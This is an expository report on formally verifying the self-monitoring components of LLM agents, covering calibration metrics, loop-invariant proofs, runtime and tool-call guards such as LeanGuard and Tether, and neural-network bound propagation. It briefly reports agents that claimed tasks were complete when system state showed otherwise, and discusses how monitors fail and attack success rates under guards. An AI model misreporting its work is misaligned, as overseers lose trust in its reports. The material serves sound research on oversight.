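# Formal verification of self-monitoring components in AI agents: what can and cannot be proven

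## What a self-monitoring component is, and what it means to prove something about it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets an exact statement of what it must do. Engineers apply it to microprocessors, compilers and railway signalling, where faults have serious consequences and tests can cover only a small fraction of possible cases. The same methods may also work, to some extent, for AI agents, and the part of an agent that judges the agent's own work looks especially suited to them.

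*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a current AI agent as a large language model (LLM) plus a harness. The model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The harness is ordinary code around the model that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps track of state, and runs the loop without a person guiding each step. Many agents also have a component that gives a confidence score, flags likely errors, or decides when to stop and ask for help. This component is called a metacognitive monitor, and the part whose work it assesses is called the object-level system.

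A monitor is an attractive target for proof because its job is narrower than the agent's, it is often much smaller than the model it checks, and a guarantee that it works would let people run an agent unsupervised for longer. But "works" can mean at least four different things, and each requires a different kind of proof.

### Object level and meta level

The vocabulary of self-monitoring comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognitive processes into an object level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level but is not itself modeled there. They took the terms from Hilbert's "metamathematics" and Carnap's "metalanguage". In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level and updates the meta level's picture of how the work is going. In control, information flows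 from the meta level to the object level and starts, continues or stops an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone handset.

Control by itself yields no information about the object level, so a system needs monitoring as a separate component. Monitoring can also exist without control. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs, is built on this separation. A system can monitor without controlling, or it can control without monitoring by applying the same policy to right and wrong outputs. An agent that asks for human approval before every tenth action is controlling without monitoring.

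Monitoring without control is the more familiar problem in LLM agents. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), models may have signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing actions. The harness in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) is designed to address this from outside the model. Its object level consists of attempts at a solution, and its meta level consists of self-assessment signals and a learned rule that turns them into decisions. The harness requests one of these signals before the first attempt.

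The split matters for verification because it separates two easily confused claims, that a low score leads to a stop and that the score is low when the work is bad. Nelson and Narens describe a 1988 experiment in which college students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. The students later recalled 49% of the items. If they followed the instruction, the stopping rule worked but their monitoring failed.

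The same thing shows up in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025), which writes the theory out as an algorithm but doesn't test it on any model. In its version of the learning loop, each item gets a score for how well the learner has mastered it, and the item leaves the list once its score reaches a threshold, the "norm of study". The norm is the target performance, raised by an allowance for forgetting. A programmer could prove that no item leaves the list with a score below the norm, but the proof would hold even if the scores were random numbers.

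### The forms a monitor takes

Metacognition in language models has no agreed definition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and finds the word used for anything from simple revision of a draft to assessing competence from a model's internal states. A proof needs a more precise starting point, such as what a component takes in and what it puts out. Grouped by these inputs and outputs, the monitors in use fall into a handful of designs.

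The design that takes the least compute uses token probabilities. The model already computes a probability for each possible next token at every step, and the harness can use the probability of the chosen answer as a confidence score. But this score measures how probable a particular wording was, so a model that spreads its probability over five phrasings of one correct answer will look unsure.

A harness can also ask the model to state its confidence, either as a number between 0 and 100 or in a phrase such as "fairly certain", and use the reply as the score. This works with any model, including those whose internals the provider does not expose. However, the score is itself generated text, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that it does not measure the same thing as the token probabilities.

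A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and is trained on answers known to be right or wrong. It requires access to the model's weights. A critic is a second model, often an LLM, trained to find mistakes in the first model's output. Shakarian (2026) points out in *Toward Artificial Metacognition* that critics, unlike plain error detectors, return comments in ordinary language as well as flagging possible errors, and the first model can use these comments to try again.

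Measuring agreement between samples needs no extra training. The harness runs the model on the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as the score. Shakarian describes a related but more elaborate method that trains many auxiliary models on the same task, then learns which patterns of disagreement among them indicate an error in the main model.

In the oldest design, the monitor checks an output against logical rules. For example, a refund may not exceed the purchase price, and a meeting may not end before it starts. People can write these rules by hand, or programs can learn them from data.

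These designs differ greatly in what a proof would have to cover. A rule is a few lines of code. A simple probe is a weighted sum of activations, mapped to a value between 0 and 1. A critic is an entire language model. A verbal confidence score has no separate component, because the same network produces both the answer and the score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) expect that isolating a system's core model from its other parts will become increasingly impractical, and they recommend evaluating the system as a whole. That may be sound advice for evaluation, but it is awkward for verification, because a proof about a component must define where that component begins and ends.

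### Error rates, calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and gets 200 of them wrong. Its monitor flags 200 outputs, and 100 of those are wrong. These counts fill a table with four cells. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) begins its account of measuring human confidence with the same kind of table.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
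| Correct output | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Wrong output | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the monitor flags as wrong, here 100 of 800, or 12.5%. The missed detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that it lets through, here 100 of 200, or 50%. Two other figures happen to have the same values but are shares of different groups of outputs. Of the 200 outputs that the monitor flags, 100 are correct, so 50% of the flags are mistaken. Of the 800 that it lets through, 100 are wrong, so a user would see an error rate of 12.5% if the agent withheld everything flagged. Without the monitor, the user would see an error rate of 20%.

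It is realistic for half of a monitor's flags to be mistaken. Shakarian cites a system for turning word problems into equations. Its error signals had a precision of 0.488, so just over half of the items it flagged were not errors.

Psychologists use these labels the other way round. Fleming and Lau call high confidence in a wrong answer a "type 2 false alarm", which is a missed detection in this report's terms.

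Most monitors give a score before they give a flag, and a score has two virtues that come apart. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: among answers given at 80%, 80% are right. Written out, with *c* for the score, a perfectly calibrated monitor satisfies

P(correct | *c* = *p*) = *p*, for every value *p* that the monitor gives.

Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Burnell and colleagues likewise distinguish the ability to estimate how likely a response is to be correct from the ability to notice errors when they occur.

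The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With *n_b* answers in bin *b* and *N* in total:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × | accuracy in *b* − average confidence in *b* |

Zero is best. Wide bins flatter a monitor, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside one bin cancel out.

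Suppose that, on the same 1,000 tasks, the monitor gives a score of 50% to every output it flags and 87.5% to every other output. Its expected calibration error on these tasks is zero, because 100 of the 200 flagged outputs are right, as are 700 of the other 800. If the scores change to 10% and 99% but the flags stay the same, the error rises to 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.115, or about 0.17. The scores are now much too low for the flagged outputs and much too high for the rest, but the monitor separates right outputs from wrong ones exactly as well as before.

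The usual measure of that separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Fleming and Lau draw the curve by taking each confidence level in turn as the cut-off between "high" and "low" and plotting the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The monitor in the example has an AUROC of 0.69 with either pair of scores.

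A second monitor gives every output a score of 80%. The agent gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right, so the monitor is perfectly calibrated and its expected calibration error is zero, but it can't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Any threshold either flags all the outputs, with a false alarm rate of 100%, or flags none, with a missed detection rate of 100%, and the AUROC is 0.5. The same thing commonly happens with people. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of a participant who correctly estimates that she got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right. She counts as calibrated even if she has no idea which quarter she got wrong. Conversely, a monitor that gives 51% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one separates them perfectly but is badly miscalibrated.

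Fleming and Lau note that measured discrimination depends on task difficulty, so the same person seems to have better metacognitive sensitivity on an easy task than on a hard one. They favour dividing the observed sensitivity by what an ideal observer could reach on the same evidence. A ratio of 0.7 then means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost in judging whether the decision was right. In the limiting case they give, someone who performs a two-choice task purely by guessing cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones, because the right answers are due to chance. A monitor that receives only the information the object-level system had is in the same position, and more training will not help it.

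### What counts as a proof

Proving something about a component requires a specification, which is an exact statement of what the component must do. "The monitor should catch mistakes" is too vague to be a specification. "Whenever the score is below 0.6, the harness sends the task to a person and performs no further tool call" comes close, once someone has defined what counts as a tool call.

A deterministic proof shows that a property holds for every input in a stated set. If the set is small, checking every input is a proof. For example, a stopping rule that takes a whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 cases to check. For larger sets, the proof has to rely on the structure of the code or network. Either way, the conclusion has no error rate, but it applies only to inputs in the stated set.

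A statistical certificate bounds an error rate only with a stated probability and under an assumption about how the data were drawn, but it can cover outputs the agent has not yet produced. The monitor in the example missed 100 of 200 wrong outputs. Suppose those 200 are independent draws from the same source as the wrong outputs the agent will produce next month. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, then gives 95% confidence that the true missed detection rate is at most 58.7%. The margin above 50% is the square root of ln(20) / (2 × 200), or about 0.087.

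The 95% in that statement means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, at most one certificate in twenty would state a bound below the true rate. It is not the probability that the monitor will catch a particular error.

People rarely write long proofs by hand, so they use verification tools. A tool is sound if everything it declares proven is true. A sound tool may still fail to prove some true statements, and even one that always returned "undecided" would be sound. Useful tools sometimes return "undecided" too, and that answer does not show that the monitor is faulty.

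The trusted base is everything the proof assumes to be correct. For ordinary software, it includes the compiler, the proof checker and the hardware. An agent's monitor adds items that are easier to overlook, such as the interface through which a provider returns token probabilities, or the parser that extracts a confidence figure from a model's reply. If a reply says that the model compared 80 records and is 30% sure of the result, a parser that takes the first number will cause the harness to attach a score of 80. A proof that every answer carries a score between 0 and 100 still holds, even though this score is wrong.

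### Four kinds of property

The things one might want to prove about a monitor sort into four kinds, according to what the statement is about.

| Kind of property | Example | What the statement ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Of the program | No answer leaves without a score | Every possible run of the code |
| Of the network over a region | Confidence stays between 0.75 and 0.85 | Every input in a stated region |
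| Of a distribution | Answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time; the missed detection rate is below 10% | Cases drawn from a stated source |
| Of truth | A flag appears exactly when the answer is wrong | Every answer, measured against a definition of "wrong" |

Properties of the program concern the harness and the monitor's code. A proof of such a property can treat the language model as a black box that may return any string, so it stays valid when the operator swaps one model for another. For the same reason, the proof cannot assume that the score is meaningful.

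Properties of the network concern the function *c*(*x*) that computes the confidence score for an input *x*. A typical statement claims that *c*(*x*) lies between 0.75 and 0.85 for every *x* within a fixed distance ε of a particular input *x₀*. If *x₀* is a photograph, this region might contain every version of the image in which no pixel has changed by more than a slight shade. Testing cannot cover every input in such a region, so a proof has to use the network's weights. The statement limits how much the score can vary near *x₀*, but does not establish that the score is right for *x₀*.

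Calibration, false alarm rates and missed detection rates depend on the object-level system and the source of tasks as well as the monitor. For example, a monitor that assigns 80% confidence to every answer becomes overconfident by 20 points when its agent gets only 60% of a harder batch of tasks right, even though the monitor's code hasn't changed.

This is also why a single run, which produces one score and one outcome, cannot show that a monitor is calibrated. If the score is 80% and the answer is wrong, the monitor may still be calibrated, since one in five such answers should be wrong. If the answer is right, a badly calibrated monitor could have produced the same result. A single run can refute calibration only if a score of 100% accompanies a wrong answer or a score of 0% accompanies a right one. By contrast, a single answer returned without a score refutes the program property that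 every answer has one. Even a batch of runs gives only imprecise evidence of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated monitor gives ten independent answers a score of 80% each, exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time, so what a finite sample can establish is a statistical question.

The remaining property is that the monitor flags an output if and only if the output is wrong, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether a monitor works. The monitor in the running example violates this specification on 200 of 1,000 tasks, with 100 false alarms and 100 misses. Proving that a better monitor never violates it requires a formal predicate for "wrong", meaning a rule that determines whether each possible output is wrong.

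Some tasks come with a predicate that defines an error. Shakarian describes a system in which a neural network fills in a Sudoku grid, a second network marks the cells that look erroneous, and a symbolic solver repairs them. A finished Sudoku grid is wrong if it changes a given digit or repeats a digit in a row, column or box, and anyone can check the second network's marks against this rule. For a finished grid, the rule itself could also replace the second network as the monitor. Software tasks sometimes allow a similar check. Van Duijn and colleagues cite agents that reported tasks as completed while the state of the system showed otherwise. Where completion means that a certain file exists or a certain record has changed, a program can compare the report with the state.

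Most of what people ask of a language model has no such rule. Nobody has a predicate for a misleading summary or a tactless email. Liu and colleagues see the same obstacle in measuring confidence, because methods borrowed from psychology typically need either constrained answer formats or an outside judgement of correctness, and extend less directly to open-ended text. An outside judgement is enough for certifying calibration and alarm rates. Human graders can mark a thousand sampled answers without being able to state the rule they follow, and the resulting certificate then concerns agreement with those graders. A deterministic proof must also cover outputs nobody has sampled, so someone has to write the predicate first. The proof then holds for the predicate as written, even if its author left something out.

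## Proofs about the monitor's program and the loop around it

The easiest properties to prove about an agent are those of its program. Such a proof treats the language model as a black box, so it can cover a whole agent loop even when the model is unverified.

### The model's output as an arbitrary value

In the loop below, the harness asks the model for an answer and a confidence score up to five times. If no attempt scores high enough, it sends the task to a person. The specification is that the harness emits an answer only if its score is at least 0.6.

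```
attempts = 0
while attempts < 5:
    (answer, score) = model(task)
    attempts = attempts + 1
    if score < 0.6:
        continue              # abstain on this attempt
    emit(answer)
    stop
send_to_person(task)
```

A proof about a loop needs an invariant, which is a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is "every answer emitted so far had a score of at least 0.6". The proof replaces the model call with a line that assigns any values at all to `answer` and `score`, a step that verification tools call "havoc". The invariant must survive every such pair of values, so the result also holds for a badly trained model or one that has just read a misleading web page. The argument then goes through the code:

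1. Before the first pass, the harness has emitted nothing, so the invariant holds.
2. The model call changes `answer` and `score` but emits nothing, so the invariant still holds.
3. If the test `score < 0.6` comes out true, the loop starts again without emitting anything.
4. If the test comes out false, the harness emits the answer. The proof must now derive that the score is at least 0.6 from the single fact that the test came out false.

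Written out, step 4 requires

not (score < 0.6) ⇒ score ≥ 0.6, for every value that `score` can hold.

This is true of ordinary numbers, but a floating-point variable can also hold NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as 0/0. Under IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, both NaN < 0.6 and NaN ≥ 0.6 are false. The code therefore doesn't abstain, the harness emits an answer whose score is not at least 0.6, and the proof fails at step 4.

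A monitor can realistically produce a NaN score. For example, a monitor that measures agreement between samples might divide the number of matching answers by the number of readable ones. If none are readable, the score is 0/0, which is NaN, and the agent emits an answer even though the monitor had no readable answers to compare.

The repair is to test for the condition that the specification demands:

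```
    if score >= 0.6:
        emit(answer)
        stop
```

Step 4 now follows immediately, because the harness emits output only when `score >= 0.6` is true. A NaN score leads to another attempt, and after five attempts, the harness refers the case to a person. A score of infinity still passes, which the specification as written allows. Restricting scores to between 0 and 1 would require stating that range in the specification and adding the upper limit to the test.

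A prover that treats scores as real numbers would have accepted the faulty version, since the real numbers contain no NaN (rounding causes a related problem in proofs about neural networks). The direction of a test matters in other systems too. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system that checks answers about data tables. Its library defines "greater than" as false whenever either value is not a number, so "not greater than" is true of a text entry. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general remedy in a program that checks an agent's tool calls. The program's evaluator distinguishes a false condition from one it could not evaluate, and it admits a call only if no evaluation error occurred, so a "not" can't turn missing data into permission.

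The counter in the loop also makes it possible to prove that the harness calls the model at most five times per task. Proving that the harness always reaches a decision requires a time limit on each call as well, because a call might never return.

### Verified runtime monitors

The same kind of reasoning has a longer history in runtime verification, where a monitor reads the events of a running system and reports any that break a formal rule. Such a monitor can fail because its code doesn't implement the rule or because the rule doesn't express what the engineers meant.

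VeriMon addresses faults in the monitor's code. It checks rules about the order and timing of events, for example that an approval must come at most a week before each large payment. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues (2019) wrote its algorithm in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. They proved that the algorithm's verdicts agree with the meaning of the rule and generated executable code from the verified version. They then compared its output with that of two unverified monitors to find discrepancies.

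A monitor can implement its rules perfectly and still fail because the rules are bad. In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer check the rules themselves. They work with Lola, a language for monitors on unmanned aircraft. An engineer using Lola defines output streams (such as "open the parachute") from input streams (such as altitude and speed). Their extension adds `assume` lines about the inputs and `assert` lines about the outputs. The Z3 solver then searches for inputs that satisfy the assumptions but violate an assertion.

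In one example, the monitor can brake on the runway, open a parachute, or abort a landing by climbing, and the assertion is that it never does two of these at once. The parachute opens when the aircraft leaves its permitted airspace. The assertion therefore holds only if landings always take place inside that airspace, and the engineer must state this as an assumption. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues), the longer version of the work, takes the user's assumptions as valid in the proof and adds a way to check them during operation.

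Because a flight has no fixed length, the proof uses induction. It covers the first moments, when default values stand in for missing earlier readings, then an arbitrary later moment, and finally the end of the stream. Baumeister and colleagues prove this method sound, but it is not complete. Dauer and colleagues give an example of a harmless monitor that their tool rejects. The monitor's running total is always zero, but the induction step starts from any total that the assertion allows, including totals that never occur.

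Dauer and colleagues applied the tool to ten existing specifications. The people who wrote them had tested them with log files and simulations and considered them correct. The tool found errors in four, including a division by zero, wrong default values, and a fuel monitor that calculated the share of fuel consumed instead of the share remaining.

In a fifth specification, the monitor gave confidence scores to two sensors. The laser sensor's score was its rating divided by the sum of both ratings, and the optical sensor's score was one minus that. The monitor classified a sensor as trustworthy if its score was at least 0.5. When the ratings were equal, both sensors qualified, which is a problem if the monitor's output decides which sensor the aircraft uses. Dauer and colleagues suggest giving one sensor priority. A proof can then establish that the monitor always picks a single sensor. The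 ratings are weighted sums with hand-set weights, though, and the proof doesn't establish that they reflect how reliable the sensors are.

### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Some agent programs store their beliefs and goals as logical statements and choose actions by applying rules to them. The agent's self-assessment is then part of the program's data, so a proof can refer to it. *Machine-Checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) formalizes a way to verify such programs in Isabelle/HOL. The agents are written in GOAL, a language in which an agent cannot have a goal that it believes is already achieved. By definition, then, a GOAL agent stops pursuing a goal once it believes the goal has been achieved.

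Dennis and Fisher (2020), in *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that an agent of this kind should make the high-level decisions of a robot or vehicle, using beliefs supplied by sensors and other components. They verify the agent by model checking, which explores every state a program can reach. The checker tries every combination of values for the incoming beliefs, much as the loop proof lets the model return anything.

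A typical proof would show that an agent hands over control whenever it believes a sensor has failed, but this would not establish that the agent forms that belief when a sensor fails. A language model stores no comparable list of beliefs, so for an LLM agent these methods apply to the harness and what it records.

### Answers that rest on a tool call

Ren's system, EG-VAR, brings machine-checked proof to the answers of an LLM agent. It labels an answer VERIFIED or returns ABSTAIN, so it acts as a monitor with selective answering. The final check belongs to Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant whose kernel, a small program at its core, checks each proof. For the question "Which crater has the largest diameter?", EG-VAR works as follows:

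1. The system starts from a Lean goal, a formal statement with a blank for the answer. In ordinary use an LLM writes this goal. In some of Ren's tests it came from a prepared file.
2. An LLM requests a table query. Ordinary Python code runs it and writes the result into a Lean file as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Here the result is a maximum of 78 km, in a row with the name "cleopatra".
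3. A further axiom, which Ren calls a lift, connects the table to the world. For this table, it states that the "name" column identifies the crater.
4. The LLM fills in the blank and proposes a proof. If the kernel accepts it, the answer is VERIFIED. If the LLM finds no acceptable proof within a set number of steps, the system abstains.

Ren's theorem on unsupported outputs applies when the verdict is VERIFIED and the Lean file uses only whitelisted axioms, a condition that a separate script checks. The theorem then guarantees that every tool observation in the proof comes from a tool call that ran earlier and appears in the log. Every other axiom comes from EG-VAR's fixed library, Lean's standard axioms, or the lifts for that table. A second theorem states that every accepted inference step passes Lean's type check. Both theorems hold whatever the LLM proposes.

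The premises are that the Lean kernel, the library, the lifts and the Python code are all trustworthy. Ren argues for one part of the last premise, that the Python code writes an observation axiom only after a successful tool call. Ren goes through each place where a function of about 300 lines writes an axiom, and uses a text search to look for any others. This proof was done by hand for one version of the program. Lean does not check it, and a later edit to the function could invalidate it.

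A VERIFIED answer can still be wrong if its source is wrong. In one test, Ren changed Egypt's population in a table to 12 and left Yemen's at about 25 million. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same tools as EG-VAR but without Lean, looked up both figures and still answered that Egypt had more people in all three runs. EG-VAR answered Yemen each time. Ren counts this as a success because the aim is to be faithful to the source, but the VERIFIED answer is wrong about the real countries.

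A wrong lift can also certify a wrong answer. One LLM drafted the lifts, a second reviewed them, and Lean checked their form. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but edited no individual entry, so "audited" mostly means that a lift passed the second LLM's review.

Finally, the formal goal may not match the question. In one case, the LLM was asked for the average market value of the top five companies in the oil and gas industry, but it left out "top five". Lean accepted a proof that the answer was 241.6, while the reference answer was 276.06. Another question was about mountain peaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The LLM's notes included a filter for the country, but its formal goal did not, and a wrong answer was again marked VERIFIED.

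EG-VAR's test results depended on this translation. With the prepared goals, EG-VAR answered all 120 table questions correctly, while the same model with the same tools but no Lean check answered 114 correctly. Some of this advantage came from the prepared goals, which had already settled ambiguous wording. When Sonnet wrote the goals, the answers to 101 of the 120 questions matched the reference. Of the other 19 questions, four were mistranslated and got answers marked VERIFIED, eight got no answer, and seven got answers that disagreed with the reference. Ren attributes those seven disagreements to ambiguous questions or errors in the benchmark. Ren reran nine of the failures with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, and two mistranslations remained.

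### Tool calls and workflows

LeanGuard and Tether apply proof to an agent's actions. In both, a monitor with explicit rules sits between the model and its tools and treats the model's proposals as untrusted input.

LeanGuard checks each tool call against a policy in Lean before the call runs. A rule may refer to past events, for example by requiring that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. The evidence comes from the database and a log of earlier events, so the model cannot meet the requirement by claiming that the customer agreed. Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, the monitor's program allows a call exactly when the policy's formal meaning does. The agent therefore cannot make a change that the policy forbids, provided that the evidence reflects the true state of the environment and every call with consequences passes through the monitor.

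Sankar and colleagues tested this with five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. The agents executed at least 33 calls forbidden by the formal policy when they ran without the guard, and none when they ran with it. The share of tasks completed went from 72.7% to 70.9% when the agent received an explanation of each refusal, but the change was not statistically significant. An LLM judge that compared the agents' actions with the original policy in ordinary language still flagged 6.5% of these episodes, down from 9.7%. The judge makes mistakes, but the formal policy covers only the part of the written policy that a tool check can enforce, so agents can still violate the written policy without violating the formal one.

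On a second benchmark, which tests resistance to malicious instructions, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents could only read data in that test, and many of the tasks required changing it. The proof guarantees that the monitor follows its policy, even if the policy is too restrictive to be useful.

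*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, handles agents that run shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. It runs each command in an isolated layer, records the command's requests to the operating system, and translates these into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". A command's changes take effect only if the policy permits them. The monitor also keeps a sensitivity label for every file. If an agent copies confidential data into a public report, the monitor relabels the report as confidential and blocks an upload it would have allowed before.

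The Lean proofs in Tether cover the policy language. They show, among other things, that rule order makes no difference and that a denied action leaves the security state unchanged. Policy authors can also prove that their own policy meets a stated goal, such as no network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. The translation from system requests to abstract actions has no such proof. Sistla and colleagues test it with randomly generated inputs and make it conservative, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them.

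On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack in the runs where it could trace all actions. It also blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The Lean proofs set no limit on these measured false alarm rates.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies the plan that an agent follows. It attaches to each step of a workflow the conditions the step needs (preconditions) and the conditions it should establish (postconditions). Lean then checks that earlier steps establish what later steps need. The proof rests on an assumption about the model that the other systems avoid. This assumption, called *LLMExec*, is that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can carry it out so that its postconditions hold. A proven workflow is therefore consistent, but a particular run can still fail.

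On each of two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used five models to compare three workflows that passed the check with three that failed it. On 50 hard software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% on average and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. With so few workflows, the comparison can't separate the effect of the checked property from other differences, and they report that the passing software workflows also tended to have better retry loops. An LLM wrote the conditions. A manual review found 36 errors in 1,460 of them, and correcting these errors changed none of the verdicts.

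In one case involving self-monitoring, a workflow that had passed the check included a step called `verify_fix`. During a run with GPT-5.2, this step accepted a software fix while tests were still failing. The proof had assumed that the step would work correctly.

### The trusted base, item by item

The proofs in this section take the following for granted, though no single system depends on every item.

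| Item | What the proof assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It expresses what people want | "At least 0.6" also admits infinity |
| Model of numbers | Numbers in the proof behave like those in the program | Real numbers have no NaN |
| Interface to the model | The score that the code tests belongs to the answer it emits | The parser that extracts a score from a reply |
| Sources and sensors | They report the world correctly | The altered population table in EG-VAR |
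| Translation into formal terms | Formal statements match what they stand for | Lifts in EG-VAR, abstract actions in Tether |
| Coverage | Every relevant action passes through the monitor | Tool calls in LeanGuard |
| Surrounding code | It builds the proof task and obeys the verdict | The Python code in EG-VAR |
| Proof tool | It accepts only valid proofs | The Lean kernel, Z3 |
| Compiler and runtime | The program that runs is the program in the proof | The Lean compiler in Tether |
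| Operating system and hardware | They execute and isolate programs correctly | The system-call tracing and network proxy in Tether |
| Language model | It can carry out each step | Lean4Agent only |

EG-VAR's active Lean library has about 1,000 lines, which an outside auditor could read in full. The Python file that calls the kernel does so at line 4,428, so that file is more than four times as long. The lifts are additional, and a single table of country populations has 63 of them.

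## Proofs about a neural network's confidence score

A proof about the harness holds whatever value the score takes. To prove something about the score itself, a verifier has to analyze the function that computes it, which in many monitors is a neural network. The network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Its weights come from training, so it has no readable logic to follow. Verifiers instead bound how far the output can move while the input stays within a stated region.

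### From a region of inputs to a range of confidence

Consider a monitor network that chooses between two labels, "correct" and "wrong". Its last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With two labels, the probability of "correct" depends only on the gap *g* between the logits:

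confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*))

This is the sigmoid function. It always rises with *g*, so a range for the gap gives a range for the confidence.

Suppose that *g* = 4*a* − 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are the outputs of two neurons in the layer before. Over the region of interest, *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *b* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The gap is smallest when *a* is at its lowest and *b* at its highest, and largest in the opposite case:

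- smallest gap: 4 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 2.4
- largest gap: 4 × 1.1 − 2 × 0.4 = 3.6

The confidence therefore lies between 0.917 and 0.973. Two short calculations cover infinitely many combinations of *a* and *b*. Interval propagation repeats this step for every neuron, layer by layer, until it reaches the output.

The result above is exact if *a* and *b* vary independently. But suppose an earlier layer computes both from a single input *x* between 0.9 and 1.1, with *a* = *x* and *b* = *x* − 0.5. Interval propagation gives the same answer because the two ranges are the same as before, but *a* can no longer be at its lowest while *b* is at its highest. Substituting *x* gives *g* = 2*x* + 1, which lies between 2.8 and 3.2, so the true confidence range is only 0.943 to 0.961. The confidence therefore always stays above 0.93, but a verifier that uses intervals could not prove it. In a deep network,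 most neurons share inputs with many others, and the overestimate of the range tends to grow with each layer.

Linear relaxation reduces this slack by tracking how each value was computed. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used version, DeepPoly, in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores lower and upper bounds, both as numbers and as linear formulas in terms of other neurons. To bound a neuron, it substitutes these formulas backwards until only the network's inputs remain, as in the substitution of *x* above.

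The nonlinear steps need an approximation. The most common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input *x* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, DeepPoly encloses the function between two straight lines:

0 ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

Let *y* = *x* − ReLU(*x*), with *x* between −1 and 2. The true range of *y* is −1 to 0, but interval propagation gives −3 to 2. With DeepPoly's upper line, *y* is at least *x* − 2(*x* + 1)/3, which is never below −1, so the lower end is exact. The upper end is still 2, because the lower line in the enclosure is zero. The line ReLU(*x*) ≥ *x* is also valid and would give the correct upper end, 0, so choosing the lines well can tighten the bounds considerably. The tool α,β-CROWN, which tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, came first in the 2026 round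 of the field's annual contest, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

An exact method splits the problem into cases. If *x* is at least zero, then ReLU(*x*) = *x* and *y* = 0. If *x* is negative, then ReLU(*x*) = 0 and *y* = *x*, which lies between −1 and 0. The true range of *y* is therefore −1 to 0. A constraint solver searches these cases for a counterexample. It receives the network as a set of equations, along with the region and the negation of the property. If no input satisfies them all, the property holds.

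*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) compares solvers with methods that propagate bounds. A solver can return a concrete input that breaks the property, but it is slow when the property is true because it has to rule out every case. Bound propagation proves true properties quickly, but when its bounds are too loose it can neither confirm nor refute the property. Current tools therefore combine the two in a method called branch and bound. They first compute a bound that is quick to compute, and split the problem into cases only where that bound is too loose to show whether the property holds.

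### What a bound on confidence leaves open

The range 0.917 to 0.973 holds whether or not the agent's answer is right, because the calculation uses the network's weights and the limits of the region, neither of which contains the correct answer. If the answer is wrong throughout the region, the proof shows that the monitor is badly overconfident throughout it.

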